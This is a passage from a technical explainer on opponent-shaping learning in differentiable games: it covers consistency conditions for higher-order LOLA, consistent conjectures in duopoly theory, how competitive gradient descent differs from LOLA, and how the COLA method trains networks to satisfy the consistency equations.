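The plus sign gives $u^*$, the value that the higher orders approach when $\alpha<3/8$. At $\alpha=0.1$, the minus sign gives $u\approx-5.85$ and an update of about $-6.85\,(x+y)-1.17$, so from the origin both riders move backwards by 1.17, where a naive learner would move forward by 0.2. As the learning rate falls towards zero, the coefficient on $x+y$ grows without limit in magnitude. This solution is still consistent, because consistency requires only that each rider's update be a correct response to the other's.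 Requiring updates to vanish as $\alpha$ goes to zero would rule it out, but that is an additional condition.

There are more, and simple substitution is enough to verify them. At $\alpha=1/2$ the higher orders alternate between the update $1$ and the update $-s$. Give one to each player:

$$f_1=1,\qquad f_2=-(x+y).$$

Each of these updates is the LOLA response to the other, so both players' forecasts are correct. The two updates that the hierarchy alternated between without converging therefore form a consistent pair, in which one player is aggressive and the other gives in. Any symmetric game whose orders alternate between exactly two updates has a consistent pair for the same reason.

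At the same rate, $f_1=c-x$ and $f_2=1-c-y$ also satisfy both equations for every number $c$. These updates move player 1 to $c$ and player 2 to $1-c$ in a single step. The losses there are $1-2c$ and $2c-1$, so the choice of $c$, which the consistency condition does not determine, decides who wins and by how much.

Nor do solutions have to be linear. Go back to the equation for a shared function of $s$, and let $g=s+f$ be the sum each rider expects after the other's step. The equation becomes $2\alpha\,g\,g'=s+2\alpha-g$. At $\alpha=1$, with $t=s+2$, its solutions satisfy

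$$(2g-t)(g+t)^2=K$$

for some constant $K$. The two published solutions are the two straight lines at $K=0$. For every positive $K$ there is also exactly one $g$ at each $t$ that is larger than both $t/2$ and $-t$, and it varies smoothly with $t$. Each of these curves is a consistent update defined for all parameters, so even if both riders must use the same function, there are infinitely many to choose from.

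This creates a coordination problem that the equations don't capture. If two riders at the origin with $\alpha=1$ each use a different one of the published solutions, the first expects a step of −2 from the other and gets 1, while the second expects 1 and gets −2. Each is off by 3. Ordinary LOLA players at that rate and position are off by 4, so two "consistent" players predict each other only slightly better unless they have picked the same solution.

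Not every game is this permissive about linear solutions (the Hamiltonian game has just one).

### The Taylor version

Taylor LOLA has a consistency condition too. Willi and colleagues replace the loss after the anticipated step with its first-order approximation:

$$f_1=-\alpha\,\nabla_1\big[L^1+(\nabla_2L^1)^\top f_2\big],\qquad f_2=-\alpha\,\nabla_2\big[L^2+(\nabla_1L^2)^\top f_1\big],$$

with the losses evaluated at the current parameters. They prove that the limit of higher-order *Taylor* LOLA satisfies these equations, under the same assumptions about convergence.

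The Taylor solution for the Tandem game is not in their paper but takes only a few lines. Since $\nabla_1L^1=2s-2$, $\nabla_2L^1=2s$ and $\nabla_{12}L^1=2$, a shared function of $s$ must satisfy

$$f=-\alpha\big[2s-2+2f+2s f'\big].$$

Try $f=ms+c$. The terms in $s$ give $m=-2\alpha-4\alpha m$, and the constants give $c=2\alpha-2\alpha c$. Therefore

$$f=-\frac{2\alpha}{1+4\alpha}(x+y)+\frac{2\alpha}{1+2\alpha}.$$

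There is one answer because the unknown function never multiplies itself or its own derivative. The exact condition squares the expected sum, which is how the quadratic equation for $u$, and with it the second root, got in. Curved functions of $s$ don't help this time either: any other solution differs from this one by a multiple of $|s|^{-1-1/(2\alpha)}$, which blows up at $s=0$. (Linear pairs in which the two riders behave differently do exist, but only at $\alpha=1/4$ and $\alpha=1/2$.)

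| | Exact, plus sign | Taylor |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | −0.146(x+y) + 0.171 | −0.143(x+y) + 0.167 |
| α = 1 | −0.5(x+y) + 1 | −0.4(x+y) + 0.667 |

At a low learning rate, the two conditions give nearly the same sensible solution. Their solutions are no longer close at $\alpha=1$, where a Taylor-consistent player is consistent with respect to an approximate loss that may be far from the real one.

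### When there is no solution

Willi and colleagues leave existence in general games as an open question. One of the simplest games already shows that the answer can't be an unqualified yes. Take $L^1=L^2=xy$, the game that Letcher and colleagues used against Nash equilibria. The exact and Taylor conditions coincide, because each loss is linear in the other player's parameter:

$$f_1=-\alpha\Big[y+f_2+x\frac{\partial f_2}{\partial x}\Big],\qquad f_2=-\alpha\Big[x+f_1+y\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial y}\Big].$$

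Comparing coefficients gives a linear solution, with the roles of $x$ and $y$ reversed for player 2:

$$f_1=\frac{2\alpha^2x-\alpha y}{1-2\alpha^2}.$$

At $\alpha=1/\sqrt2$, about 0.707, the denominator is zero. Could a curved function fill the gap? Look only at the line $x=0$, and write $\varphi(y)$ for $f_1(0,y)$. The term with $\partial f_2/\partial x$ drops out, and putting the second equation into the first leaves $y\varphi'=\varphi+\sqrt2\,y$. Its solutions are

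$$\varphi(y)=y\big(\sqrt2\,\ln|y|+C\big),$$

where $C$ is a constant. Every one of them has an infinite slope at $y=0$. Hence no pair of update functions that is differentiable everywhere can be consistent in this game at this rate.

This failure occurs at a single rate, and I doubt it matters much in practice. But nearby rates can produce very large coefficients for a learning rate below 1. At $\alpha=0.7$, for example, the solution is $f_1=49x-35y$. A general existence theorem would have to exclude some combinations of game and rate, or else allow update functions with kinks or worse irregularities.

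### What a consistent player still gets wrong

A consistent player knows the other's step exactly but ignores its own. In the first equation, $f_2$ appears inside the loss and $f_1$ does not, so player 1 evaluates its loss as if it were going to stay put. In *Meta-Value Learning*, Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville (2023) make this objection to LOLA and several of its descendants, and propose a wider condition in which every player moves at once. In the Tandem game at $\alpha=0.1$, both riders start at the origin and step forward by 0.171 under the sensible consistent solution. Player 1 takes its gradient at (0, 0.171), where its loss is 0.03, but the players arrive at (0.171, 0.171), where its loss is −0.22.

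The timing error described earlier, which Letcher and colleagues also point out, remains too. If player 1 pushes one unit further than usual, a consistent player 2 will hold back by 0.146, the amount player 1 expects, but one turn later than player 1 expects.

In the equations, $\alpha$ is both the learning rate at which a player moves and the rate at which the other player expects it to move. Willi and colleagues consider only the case where the two are equal. The two players can have different rates, since each player's real rate can go in its own equation, but consistency fails if a player's assumed rate differs from its real one. If two riders solve the equations at $\alpha=1$ and then take only a tenth of each step, each forecasts a move of 1 at the origin and sees a move of 0.1. Letcher suggested assuming a high rate to strengthen shaping, which creates the same mismatch whenever the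 real rate stays low.

### Consistent conjectures in economics

Economists met the same problem about ninety years earlier, in the theory of duopoly, a market with two sellers. In 1924 Arthur Bowley described a model in which each firm chooses its output while allowing for how the rival's output will react. That supposed reaction later became known as *conjectural variation*. Hollway's *Conjectural Variations with Fewer Apologies* describes two responses to the model. Heinrich von Stackelberg objected in 1934 that both firms act as leaders, each expecting the other to follow. Wassily Leontief agreed in a 1936 review that such firms generally don't "behave according to the expectations of the other", but noted that one could imagine a case where they do. Stackelberg's objection also applies to two LOLA players, since each expects the other to be a naive learner, and the case Leontief imagined,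 where both firms' expectations are correct, corresponds to consistency.

The idea lay idle until around 1980. Bresnahan (1981), in *Duopoly models with consistent conjectures*, gave it the form that later writers use: a firm's conjecture is consistent if it equals the slope of the rival's actual reaction function at the equilibrium. Holt (1982), in *An Experimental Test of the Consistent-Conjectures Hypothesis*, works through the simplest case. Two firms produce the same good at no cost, and the price is $A-B(x_1+x_2)$. If firm 1 believes that each extra unit it sells will change its rival's output by $\lambda$, its profit is highest where

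$$A-Bx_2-(2+\lambda)Bx_1=0.$$

So firm 1's output changes by $-1/(2+\lambda)$ for each extra unit the rival sells. Setting this equal to $\lambda$ gives $(\lambda+1)^2=0$, or $\lambda=-1$. Each firm expects the rival to offset its output changes completely, concludes that it can't affect the price, and expands until the price equals cost and profits are zero. Both firms do worse with correct beliefs than under the usual Cournot assumption, where each firm wrongly supposes that its rival won't react.

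The theory also had the problem of multiple solutions. For differentiated goods and rising costs, *Conjectural Variations and Evolutionary Stability* (Müller and Normann, 2005) derives a quadratic equation with two candidate slopes, much like the two values of $u$ in the Tandem game. One slope can be rejected because it puts the firm at a minimum of profit instead of a maximum. LOLA doesn't rule out roots this way, because a gradient step exists whichever way the loss curves. In the Tandem game, such a test would reject neither root, since the anticipated loss curves upwards for both. Bresnahan proposed a looser definition in 1983, but *Consistent Conjectures Equilibria* (1988) showed that every outcome satisfies it.

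The evidence is mixed on whether real decision-makers end up with consistent conjectures. Holt paired 24 students as sellers in a market where total output would be 12 under collusion, 16 under Cournot behaviour and 24 under consistent conjectures. Final outputs averaged between 14 and 16, and no pair finished above 21. Each student would have earned 45 cents a round at a total output of 24, compared with 77 cents at the symmetric Cournot outcome, which probably explains why no pair produced that much.

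Evolutionary models support the opposite conclusion. In Dixon and Somma's *The evolution of consistent conjectures* (2003), firms with fixed beliefs meet in random pairs, and the more profitable beliefs spread. The population converges on beliefs close to the consistent one. Müller and Normann reach a similar result for both price and quantity competition, with one exception, quantity competition with identical goods and constant marginal cost, which is Holt's case. A firm whose belief makes it more aggressive can take profit from its rival, so the belief spreads even though every firm earns less once all of them hold it. None of these models involves learning rules like LOLA, but they give a reason not to assume that accuracy and cooperation go together.

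More recent work on continuous games comes closer to the LOLA equations. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (2023), Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden write consistency as a pair of partial differential equations. As in LOLA's shaping term, the derivative of one player's conjecture enters that player's condition for the best action. They then keep only the linear part of each conjecture, whose slopes are fixed points of an iteration.

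Calderone, Chasnov and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Conjectural Variations Equilibrium*, study that iteration for quadratic costs. Each player best-responds to its current conjecture, and the rival adopts the slope of that response as its next conjecture, so this is a cousin of higher-order LOLA. Consistent slopes have to solve a pair of coupled Riccati equations, which are quadratic equations with matrices as unknowns. When each player controls one number and the game is symmetric, with player 1's cost equal to $\tfrac12Ax^2+Bxy+\tfrac12Dy^2$ plus linear terms, their equations reduce to

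$$BL^2+(A+D)L+B=0,$$

where $L$ is the slope both players conjecture. A real solution requires $|A+D|\ge2|B|$. The cost $\tfrac12x^2+xy$ fails the test, so players with that cost have no consistent linear conjectures at all.

For larger games, Calderone and colleagues build a matrix from the two cost functions and look at its eigenvalues. If player 1 has n parameters and the n largest eigenvalues are strictly larger in magnitude than the rest, exactly one solution is stable under the iteration. In five random games where the players had 50 and 60 parameters, the iteration converged to that solution every time. If the cutoff after the nth eigenvalue separates a pair of complex eigenvalues, real conjectures oscillate instead.

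These theorems don't transfer directly to LOLA. They assume that players jump to their best action and that a conjecture links one action to another at an equilibrium, whereas LOLA players take a step, using an update function that covers every position. The step matters in the Tandem game, where the only consistent slope is −1. Each rider then expects the other to cancel every push, sees no downside to pushing, and wants to push without limit, so there is no equilibrium. LOLA's consistency equations have solutions in the same game at every learning rate, because a finite rate keeps the step finite.

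Economists also don't know whether consistent conjectures exist in general when costs aren't quadratic. *Learning in Conjectural Stackelberg Games* (2025) still describes existence as hard to establish, and notes that duopolies with quadratic marginal costs may have no polynomial consistent conjectures.

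## Why competitive gradient descent is not the closed-form answer

With a formula for the infinite-order update, we would not need to compute successive orders or search for functions that solve the consistency equations. *Competitive Gradient Descent* (Schäfer and Anandkumar, 2019) does not provide one, although it seemed to until 2022. The paper proposes a learning rule that needs one matrix inverse per step, and states that expanding the inverse as a series would give higher-order LOLA. This is wrong, because the rule does no opponent shaping. The rule does work well for its intended purpose, finding equilibria in competitive games.

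### A small game at every step

An ordinary gradient step is the solution to a small problem: minimize a straight-line approximation of the loss, plus a penalty for moving far from the point where the approximation was made. Schäfer and Anandkumar extend this to two players who choose their steps at the same time. Player 1 picks a step $d_1$ to minimize

$$d_1^\top\nabla_1L^1+d_1^\top\nabla_{12}L^1\,d_2+d_2^\top\nabla_2L^1+\frac{1}{2\alpha}\|d_1\|^2,$$

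and player 2 picks $d_2$ in the same way. This approximation is *bilinear*, meaning linear in each player's step separately. The second term lets the value of one player's step depend on the other's. Without it, both players would take naive steps.

The update is the Nash equilibrium of this local game. Setting each player's derivative to zero gives

$$d_1=-\alpha\big(\nabla_1L^1+\nabla_{12}L^1\,d_2\big),\qquad d_2=-\alpha\big(\nabla_2L^2+\nabla_{21}L^2\,d_1\big).$$

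These are linear equations in the two steps. Write $\xi$ for the players' stacked gradients, as before, and $H_o$ for the matrix $H$ with its diagonal blocks set to zero. The solution is

$$\begin{pmatrix}d_1\\d_2\end{pmatrix}=-\alpha\,(I+\alpha H_o)^{-1}\xi.$$

Just as $1/(1+r)$ equals $1-r+r^2-\dots$ for small $r$, the inverse expands into a series when the eigenvalues of $\alpha H_o$ are smaller than 1 in magnitude:

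$$-\alpha\big(\xi-\alpha H_o\xi+\alpha^2H_o^2\xi-\dots\big).$$

Schäfer and Anandkumar read this series as "What I think that they think that I think". The first term alone is a player's best step if the opponent stays put. Adding the second term gives the best step if the opponent assumes that the player stays put, and so on up to the equilibrium. They state that the two-term version, which they call linearized competitive gradient descent, "coincides with first order LOLA", and that the longer series "would recover high order LOLA".

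If that were true, the full inverse would be the infinite-order LOLA update. It would need no derivatives beyond the second, and it could be computed even at learning rates where the sequence of higher-order LOLA updates does not converge.

### The missing shaping term

Willi and colleagues corrected the claim in 2022. The two-term version gives player 1 the step

$$-\alpha\nabla_1L^1+\alpha^2\,\nabla_{12}L^1\,\nabla_2L^2,$$

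which is its own gradient plus the anticipation term. This is LookAhead, the rule that Zhang and Lesser proposed in 2010. Foerster and colleagues had already contrasted LOLA with that earlier work in their original paper, because Zhang and Lesser's players respond to a predicted update without trying to influence it. Taylor LOLA has a further term, $\alpha^2\,\nabla_{12}L^2\,\nabla_2L^1$.

In the Tandem game, $\nabla_{12}L^2=2$ and $\nabla_2L^1=2(x+y)$, so their product is $4(x+y)$. Player 2's product is the same, so the two rules differ by $4\alpha^2(x+y)$ for each player and agree only on the line $x+y=0$.

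Higher orders don't bring the term back. Willi and colleagues define higher-order LookAhead by the recursion

$$f_1^{n+1}=-\alpha\big(\nabla_1L^1+\nabla_{12}L^1\,f_2^n\big),$$

with a matching equation for player 2, and prove by induction that order $n$ is the series cut off after the power $H_o^n$. Higher-order Taylor LOLA would also have $(\nabla_1f_2^n)^\top\nabla_2L^1$ inside the bracket. LookAhead has no such term because each level treats the other's step as a constant.

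The two recursions are easy to compare in the Tandem game at $\alpha=0.1$:

| Order | Step at (0, 0), both recursions | Series at (0.5, 0.5) | Higher-order Taylor LOLA at (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.168 | 0 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 0.1664 | 0 | 0.027 |
| Limit | 0.1667 | 0 | 0.024 |

At the origin, the series and LOLA agree at every order because player 2's move has no first-order effect on player 1's loss, so there is nothing to gain by shaping. At the stable fixed point $(0.5,0.5)$, the series gives no movement at any order, while every LOLA order from 1 up pushes forward.

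The third term of the local game, $d_2^\top\nabla_2L^1$, is the effect of player 2's step on player 1's loss, which is the quantity LOLA differentiates to shape its opponent. In competitive gradient descent, player 1 takes $d_2$ as given when it chooses $d_1$, so the term is a constant that doesn't affect the solution, and the shaping is lost.

As a result, the method makes the same moves in some games of conflict as in games of pure cooperation. Subtracting $2y$ from player 1's loss in the Tandem game and $2x$ from player 2's gives both riders the same loss, $(x+y)^2-2(x+y)$, and no reason to compete. Neither player's own gradient changes, so $\xi$ and $H_o$ stay the same, and so do the moves of competitive gradient descent. LOLA's shaping factor does change, from $4(x+y)$ to $4(x+y-1)$, which is zero on the line of stable fixed points. LOLA players therefore stay on that line in the shared-loss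 game.

### Substituting into the consistency equations

The correction includes a second, independent check. If the full inverse were infinite-order LOLA, it would have to satisfy the consistency equations wherever the series converges, which in the Tandem game means $\alpha<1/2$. There the update is

$$f_1=f_2=-\frac{2\alpha\,(x+y-1)}{1+2\alpha}.$$

Substituting $f_2$ into player 1's exact consistency equation gives back

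$$f_1+\frac{4\alpha^2(x+y+2\alpha)}{(1+2\alpha)^2}.$$

The extra fraction should be zero, but is zero only on the line $x+y=-2\alpha$. For example, at $(0.5,0.5)$ with $\alpha=0.1$, a player using competitive gradient descent stays still, while the LOLA response to an opponent using it is a step of 0.033.

Competitive gradient descent also fails to satisfy the Taylor equation, with a gap of $4\alpha^2(x+y)/(1+2\alpha)$. The published version mistakenly squares the denominator, but this doesn't affect the conclusion. The Taylor-consistent solution derived earlier has the same constant term as competitive gradient descent, but shaping changes the coefficient on $x+y$ from $-2\alpha/(1+2\alpha)$ to $-2\alpha/(1+4\alpha)$.

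### Zero-sum games are no exception

In a zero-sum game, one player's loss is always the other's gain. Willi and colleagues remark in their survey of related work that competitive gradient descent does address the inconsistency in such games, though not in general. The Hamiltonian game, $L^1=xy$ and $L^2=-xy$, is a simple test. Inverting the matrix gives

$$f_1=-\frac{\alpha(y+\alpha x)}{1+\alpha^2},\qquad f_2=\frac{\alpha(x-\alpha y)}{1+\alpha^2}.$$

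After player 2's step, player 1's loss is

$$x(y+f_2)=\frac{x(y+\alpha x)}{1+\alpha^2}.$$

Differentiating with respect to $x$ and multiplying by $-\alpha$ gives the right-hand side of player 1's consistency equation:

$$-\frac{\alpha(y+2\alpha x)}{1+\alpha^2}.$$

This differs from $f_1$ by $-\alpha^2x/(1+\alpha^2)$, so competitive gradient descent is inconsistent here too, by the paper's definition. It is also inconsistent under the Taylor condition, because the two conditions coincide in this game. The remark also conflicts with the paper's appendix, which proves that the only linear consistent update for player 1 is $-\alpha(y+2\alpha x)/(1+2\alpha^2)$.

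The gap is large at high learning rates. At $(1,0)$ with $\alpha=1$, competitive gradient descent moves player 1 by −0.5, while the LOLA response to the same opponent is −1. Both rules reduce $x$ because player 2 is about to raise $y$, which increases player 1's loss when $x$ is positive. LOLA also accounts for how a smaller $x$ gives player 2 less reason to raise $y$, and here this second effect is as large as the first.

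The method's forecasts are right in the weaker sense that each player's step is the best response, in the local game, to the step the other player actually takes. But this holds in every game, so it can't be what sets zero-sum games apart.

The zero-sum case may instead explain the original mistake. When $L^2=-L^1$, the anticipation and shaping terms are equal. The 2018 version of LOLA kept only shaping and LookAhead keeps only anticipation, so the two rules make the same update in a zero-sum game. Schäfer and Anandkumar list the update rules side by side only for zero-sum games, where their claim about first-order LOLA is correct for the rule Foerster and colleagues published.

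The match doesn't extend to higher orders. In the Hamiltonian game, if we drop the anticipation term at every order, second-order LOLA is the same as first-order LOLA, $-\alpha(y+\alpha x)$, but the three-term series gives $-\alpha\big((1-\alpha^2)y+\alpha x\big)$.

The identification persisted in some later work. *Competitive Policy Optimization* (Prajapat, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2020), which Anandkumar co-wrote, adapted the method to reinforcement learning in zero-sum games. It labels the first two terms of the series LOLA and the whole series "infinite recursion reasoning". Schäfer and Anandkumar then wrote *Polymatrix Competitive Gradient Descent* (Ma, Letcher and colleagues, 2021) with Letcher, who later co-wrote the correction. That paper cites LOLA without repeating the claim. The 2019 paper credits Letcher with finding an error in one of its convergence theorems, but it still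 contains both statements about LOLA. The 2022 correction seems to have no published reply.

### Recursion over moves and recursion over learning rules

"What I think that they think" can describe two different calculations. In competitive gradient descent, the recursion is over the players' steps, each just a list of numbers, while the parameters stay fixed. Player 1 responds to the step it expects from player 2, player 2 responds to that response, and so on until neither step changes.

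Higher-order LOLA is a recursion over learning rules. Each level passes up a function that gives the other player's step at every setting of the parameters. The shaping term depends on that function's values at neighbouring points, so the self-consistency condition, unlike the equations for competitive gradient descent, can't be solved one point at a time.

Of the duopoly models in the previous section, competitive gradient descent is most like Cournot's, in which each firm takes the rival's output as given. Its recursion therefore never produces a conjecture about how the opponent will react, even when carried to infinity.

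A recursion over moves can also fail to converge. In the Tandem game at $\alpha=1/2$, a rider using naive learning treats the other as fixed and closes the whole gap to the line $x+y=1$. Under first-order LookAhead, each rider responds to that naive step by staying still. Under second-order LookAhead, each responds to the other staying still by closing the whole gap again. The matrix has no inverse at this rate, because any two steps that together close the gap are an equilibrium of the local game. Schäfer and Anandkumar note that the inverse exists for almost all step sizes, and for all step sizes in zero-sum games.

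### What the method does offer

Competitive gradient descent has no shaping term, so it doesn't push players off a stable fixed point. Its update is an invertible matrix times $\xi$, so it is zero exactly where both players' own gradients are zero. LookAhead also stays at such points, and Letcher and colleagues proved that it converges to nearby stable fixed points if $H$ is invertible there and the learning rate is small enough.

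The full inverse lets the players take larger steps without diverging. In the Hamiltonian game, where naive learners spiral outwards, a step of competitive gradient descent divides the squared distance from the origin by $1+\alpha^2$, so the players converge at any learning rate, and faster at higher ones. A LookAhead step multiplies the squared distance by $1-\alpha^2+\alpha^4$, which is below 1 only when $\alpha<1$. Schäfer and Anandkumar saw this difference when they tested a step size of 0.2 with losses $\pm kxy$. At $k=6$, equivalent to a learning rate of 1.2 in the original game, every method they tried except competitive gradient descent diverged.

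That tolerance applies only to the interaction between the players. In another test, the losses were $k(x^2-y^2)$ and its negative, so neither player's gradient depended on the other's variable. Competitive gradient descent then reduces to ordinary gradient descent, and at $k=6$ it diverged, as did the other methods tested.

Ma and colleagues made this precise and extended the method to any number of players. They split $H$ into a symmetric part $S$, which represents shared interests and each player's own curvature, and an antisymmetric part, which represents competition. If $H$ is invertible, their theorem guarantees local convergence for step sizes below $1/(4\|S\|)$, however strong the competition.

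The theorem is stated for local Nash equilibria, but the proof requires $S$ to be positive semi-definite, which is the condition for a *stable* fixed point. The difference matters in the game $L^1=L^2=xy$, where the origin is a Nash equilibrium and $H$ is invertible. From $(1,-1)$ at $\alpha=0.1$, the method moves further from the origin, to about $(1.11,-1.11)$, which is the better direction because both losses fall.

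In four-player versions of Snake and a simple soccer game, agents trained with the extended method won more than twice as often as agents trained with naive learning or two other rules. The method's guarantees are strongest in competitive games like these. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, Willi and colleagues found that it ended in mutual defection even at a high rate. Ma and colleagues leave open how it affects the players' collective welfare.

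## COLA: learning update functions that satisfy the condition

Higher-order LOLA reaches a consistent pair of updates only when the learning rate is low enough, and competitive gradient descent solves a different problem. Willi and colleagues therefore search for a consistent pair directly. Their method, Consistent LOLA (COLA), uses two small neural networks as the update functions and trains them until the two sides of each consistency equation nearly match.

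### The algorithm

Each network takes both players' parameters as input and outputs one player's next change. Write $f_1$ and $f_2$ for the networks and $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ for their weights. At any pair of parameters, the consistency losses are

$$C_1=\big\|f_1+\alpha\nabla_1\big[L^1(\theta_1,\theta_2+f_2)\big]\big\|,\qquad C_2=\big\|f_2+\alpha\nabla_2\big[L^2(\theta_1+f_1,\theta_2)\big]\big\|.$$

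$C_1$ is the distance between the step $f_1$ and the LOLA response to $f_2$. If both losses are zero at every point, the pair is consistent. The experiments use squared distances, as in this outline:

```
choose the game, the rate α and a region Θ of parameters
give networks f1 and f2 random starting weights

repeat until the loss stops falling:
    draw a batch of pairs (θ1, θ2) uniformly from Θ
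    for each pair:
        t1 = -α ∇1[ L1(θ1, θ2 + f2(θ1, θ2)) ]
        t2 = -α ∇2[ L2(θ1 + f1(θ1, θ2), θ2) ]
        C  = |f1 - t1|² + |f2 - t2|²
    adjust the weights of both networks to lower the average C

freeze both networks and pick starting parameters θ1, θ2
repeat:
    θ1, θ2 = θ1 + f1(θ1, θ2), θ2 + f2(θ1, θ2)
```

The first loop trains the networks on isolated points, in any order, without playing the game. In the second loop, the networks' weights are fixed, so each player computes its step with one pass through a network and no differentiation.

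In the Tandem game at $\alpha=0.1$, for example, two networks that output the naive step would each be off by the 0.032 found earlier at the origin, so the summed squared loss there would be about 0.002. Training changes the weights of both networks, and the targets change too because each depends on the other network's output.

Physics-informed neural networks solve differential equations in much the same way, by minimizing the error at sampled points, but they normally have to satisfy boundary conditions too. COLA has no boundary conditions, so its loss is the same for every consistent pair of update functions.

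### Why second derivatives are enough

Each new order of higher-order LOLA differentiates the update below it, so it requires another derivative. Willi and colleagues report that COLA never requires more than second-order derivatives. Player 1's target contains first derivatives of the game's loss and $\nabla_1f_2$, the derivative of the other network with respect to its input. Training then differentiates once more, with respect to the networks' weights, which introduces second derivatives of the loss and of the network.

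In COLA, $f_2$ is a separate function with its own slope. If the pair is consistent, that slope already includes player 2's response to player 1, player 1's response to that response, and so on. How deeply the players anticipate each other affects the values the network has to learn, but not the number of differentiations required.

### What the method requires

COLA needs both players' loss functions to compute the targets, and both players' current parameters to compute every step. Willi and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes access to "the ground-truth model of the opponent". The targets also depend on the rate $\alpha$, so a different rate or a different game requires new networks.

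Players who use different consistent pairs of networks mispredict each other's updates, so two COLA players need networks from the same training run or from separate runs that learned the same update functions.

The networks in the published experiments are tiny:

| | Polynomial games | Games with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | one, 8 ReLU units | three, 16 tanh units each |
| Region for each parameter | −1 to 1 | −7 to 7 |
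| Pairs per batch | 8 | 64 |
| Training steps | 120,000 | 800 or 80,000 in one Matching Pennies comparison |

A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones unchanged, while a tanh unit squashes its input smoothly into the range −1 to 1. Both setups use Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, and the polynomial games also use a learning rate that shrinks during training. In the Tandem game, a network with 33 weights is trained on 960,000 sampled pairs to learn a function defined by three numbers. When the hierarchy converges, it yields the same function with a few multiplications.

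The choice of region matters because training checks consistency only inside it. In the games with probabilities, the parameters are log-odds, and the range from −7 to 7 covers probabilities from about 0.001 to 0.999. Sampling is uniform in log-odds, so most sampled probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Only 31% of the values drawn for a single parameter correspond to a probability between 0.1 and 0.9.

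That is harmless with one parameter per player but could matter in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where the two players have ten in total. The chance that a point drawn in training has all ten probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 is about 1 in 108,000, so a run as long as the longer one for Matching Pennies would draw about 50 such points. The comparison algorithms in that game start from parameters with a standard deviation of 1, which puts all ten probabilities in that range about three quarters of the time. If the COLA players start the same way, they usually begin in a region that training rarely sampled.

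Zhao and colleagues object that COLA defines consistency using gradients, so describing the same strategies with different parameters changes what counts as consistent.

### How consistent the trained networks are

In the Tandem game, COLA's average consistency loss lies between $1\times10^{-14}$ and $6\times10^{-14}$ at every rate tested, from 0.01 to 1. The experiments use PyTorch, which by default stores numbers to about seven digits. Squaring an error in the seventh digit gives roughly $10^{-14}$, so these networks are about as consistent as that precision allows. The losses are similar for the Hamiltonian game and slightly higher for the Balduzzi game, but still below $10^{-12}$. A ReLU network can represent a linear function exactly, and all three games have linear solutions.

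The other four games are harder because their solutions are curved. These games are one-shot Matching Pennies, the iterated prisoner's dilemma, Ultimatum (one player proposes a split of some money and the other accepts or refuses) and Chicken (two drivers head for each other and each decides whether to swerve).

To put the losses in context, the last column below gives the consistency loss of two players who never move, calculated here from the payoffs. Their update is zero and the LOLA response to it is the naive step, so their loss is the average squared gradient. It uses the same scale as the published losses, the squared gap for both players divided by $\alpha^2$. As a check on that scale, a small-step calculation gives LOLA losses of $9.6\times10^{-6}$ in Matching Pennies at $\alpha=1$ and $8.8\times10^{-4}$ in Chicken at $\alpha=0.01$, close to the published values.

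| Game | α | LOLA | Fourth order | COLA | Neither player moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Pennies | 10 | 0.06 | 6.56 | 0.002 | 0.07 |
| | 1 | $9\times10^{-6}$ | $4\times10^{-9}$ | $3\times10^{-6}$ | 0.07 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 39.6 | 381 | 1.06 | not calculated |
| | 0.03 | 0.002 | $9\times10^{-8}$ | 0.16 | not calculated |
| Ultimatum | 1.1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.17 |
| | 0.1 | $2\times10^{-7}$ | $6\times10^{-13}$ | $4\times10^{-6}$ | 0.17 |
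| Chicken | 1 | 2,429 | 46,637 | 0.01 | 100 |
| | 0.1 | 12.0 | 73.3 | 0.70 | 100 |
| | 0.01 | 0.0009 | $6\times10^{-9}$ | 0.0005 | 100 |

Each of these games, like the polynomial ones, has a threshold rate above which higher orders of LOLA do worse. Fourth-order LOLA is far more consistent than COLA below the threshold, but only COLA comes close to consistency above it. The threshold is between 1 and 5 for Matching Pennies, roughly 0.7 to 1.1 for Ultimatum, and between 0.03 and 1 for the prisoner's dilemma. Willi and colleagues put it between 0.01 and 0.05 for Chicken.

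At high rates, some of these forecasts do worse than a baseline in which neither player moves. In Matching Pennies at $\alpha=10$, LOLA's consistency loss is about the same as the baseline's, and fourth-order LOLA's is almost a hundred times higher. In Chicken at $\alpha=1$, LOLA's loss is about 24 times the baseline's, while COLA's is a ten-thousandth of it, which means a typical gap of about 1% of the naive gradient.

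COLA's loss stops improving at low rates. In Matching Pennies, it stays between $2\times10^{-6}$ and $3\times10^{-6}$ at every rate from 0.01 to 1, while LOLA's loss keeps falling as the rate decreases. COLA's loss levels off because a small network can fit a curved function only so accurately. The remaining loss corresponds to a typical gap of under 1% of the naive gradient, so it is not a serious defect in that game.

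COLA fits worst in the prisoner's dilemma. At $\alpha=0.03$ its loss of 0.16 is about 80 times that of ordinary LOLA, so LOLA is the better choice for consistency at that rate, and second-order LOLA, with a loss of $5\times10^{-6}$, is better still. At $\alpha=1$, COLA's loss of 1.06 is much lower than any alternative's but still far from zero. Willi and colleagues leave finding more consistent solutions to future work. Training on more points from the interior of the region, or on points that players actually visit, would be an obvious thing to try.

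In Chicken, COLA's worst loss is 0.70, at $\alpha=0.1$, and the paper notes that consistent solutions seem harder to find around that learning rate. Some of this is due to the loss being divided by $\alpha^2$. Without that division, the typical gap in the actual step is 0.084 at $\alpha=0.1$, 0.087 at 0.5 and 0.1 at 1, all in log-odds. The step is therefore no less accurate at 0.1 than at the higher rates. It becomes much more accurate below 0.1, with a gap of about 0.0002 at $\alpha=0.01$.

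In the Chicken results, competitive gradient descent has a loss of 0.04 at $\alpha=0.01$, more than 40 times LOLA's. At a rate this low, ignoring the other player's response is a bigger mistake than assuming that player is a naive learner.

### Whether the updates point the same way

The other comparison is the *cosine similarity* between two updates, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, −1 if they point in opposite directions and 0 if they are at right angles. Willi and colleagues average it over sampled points.

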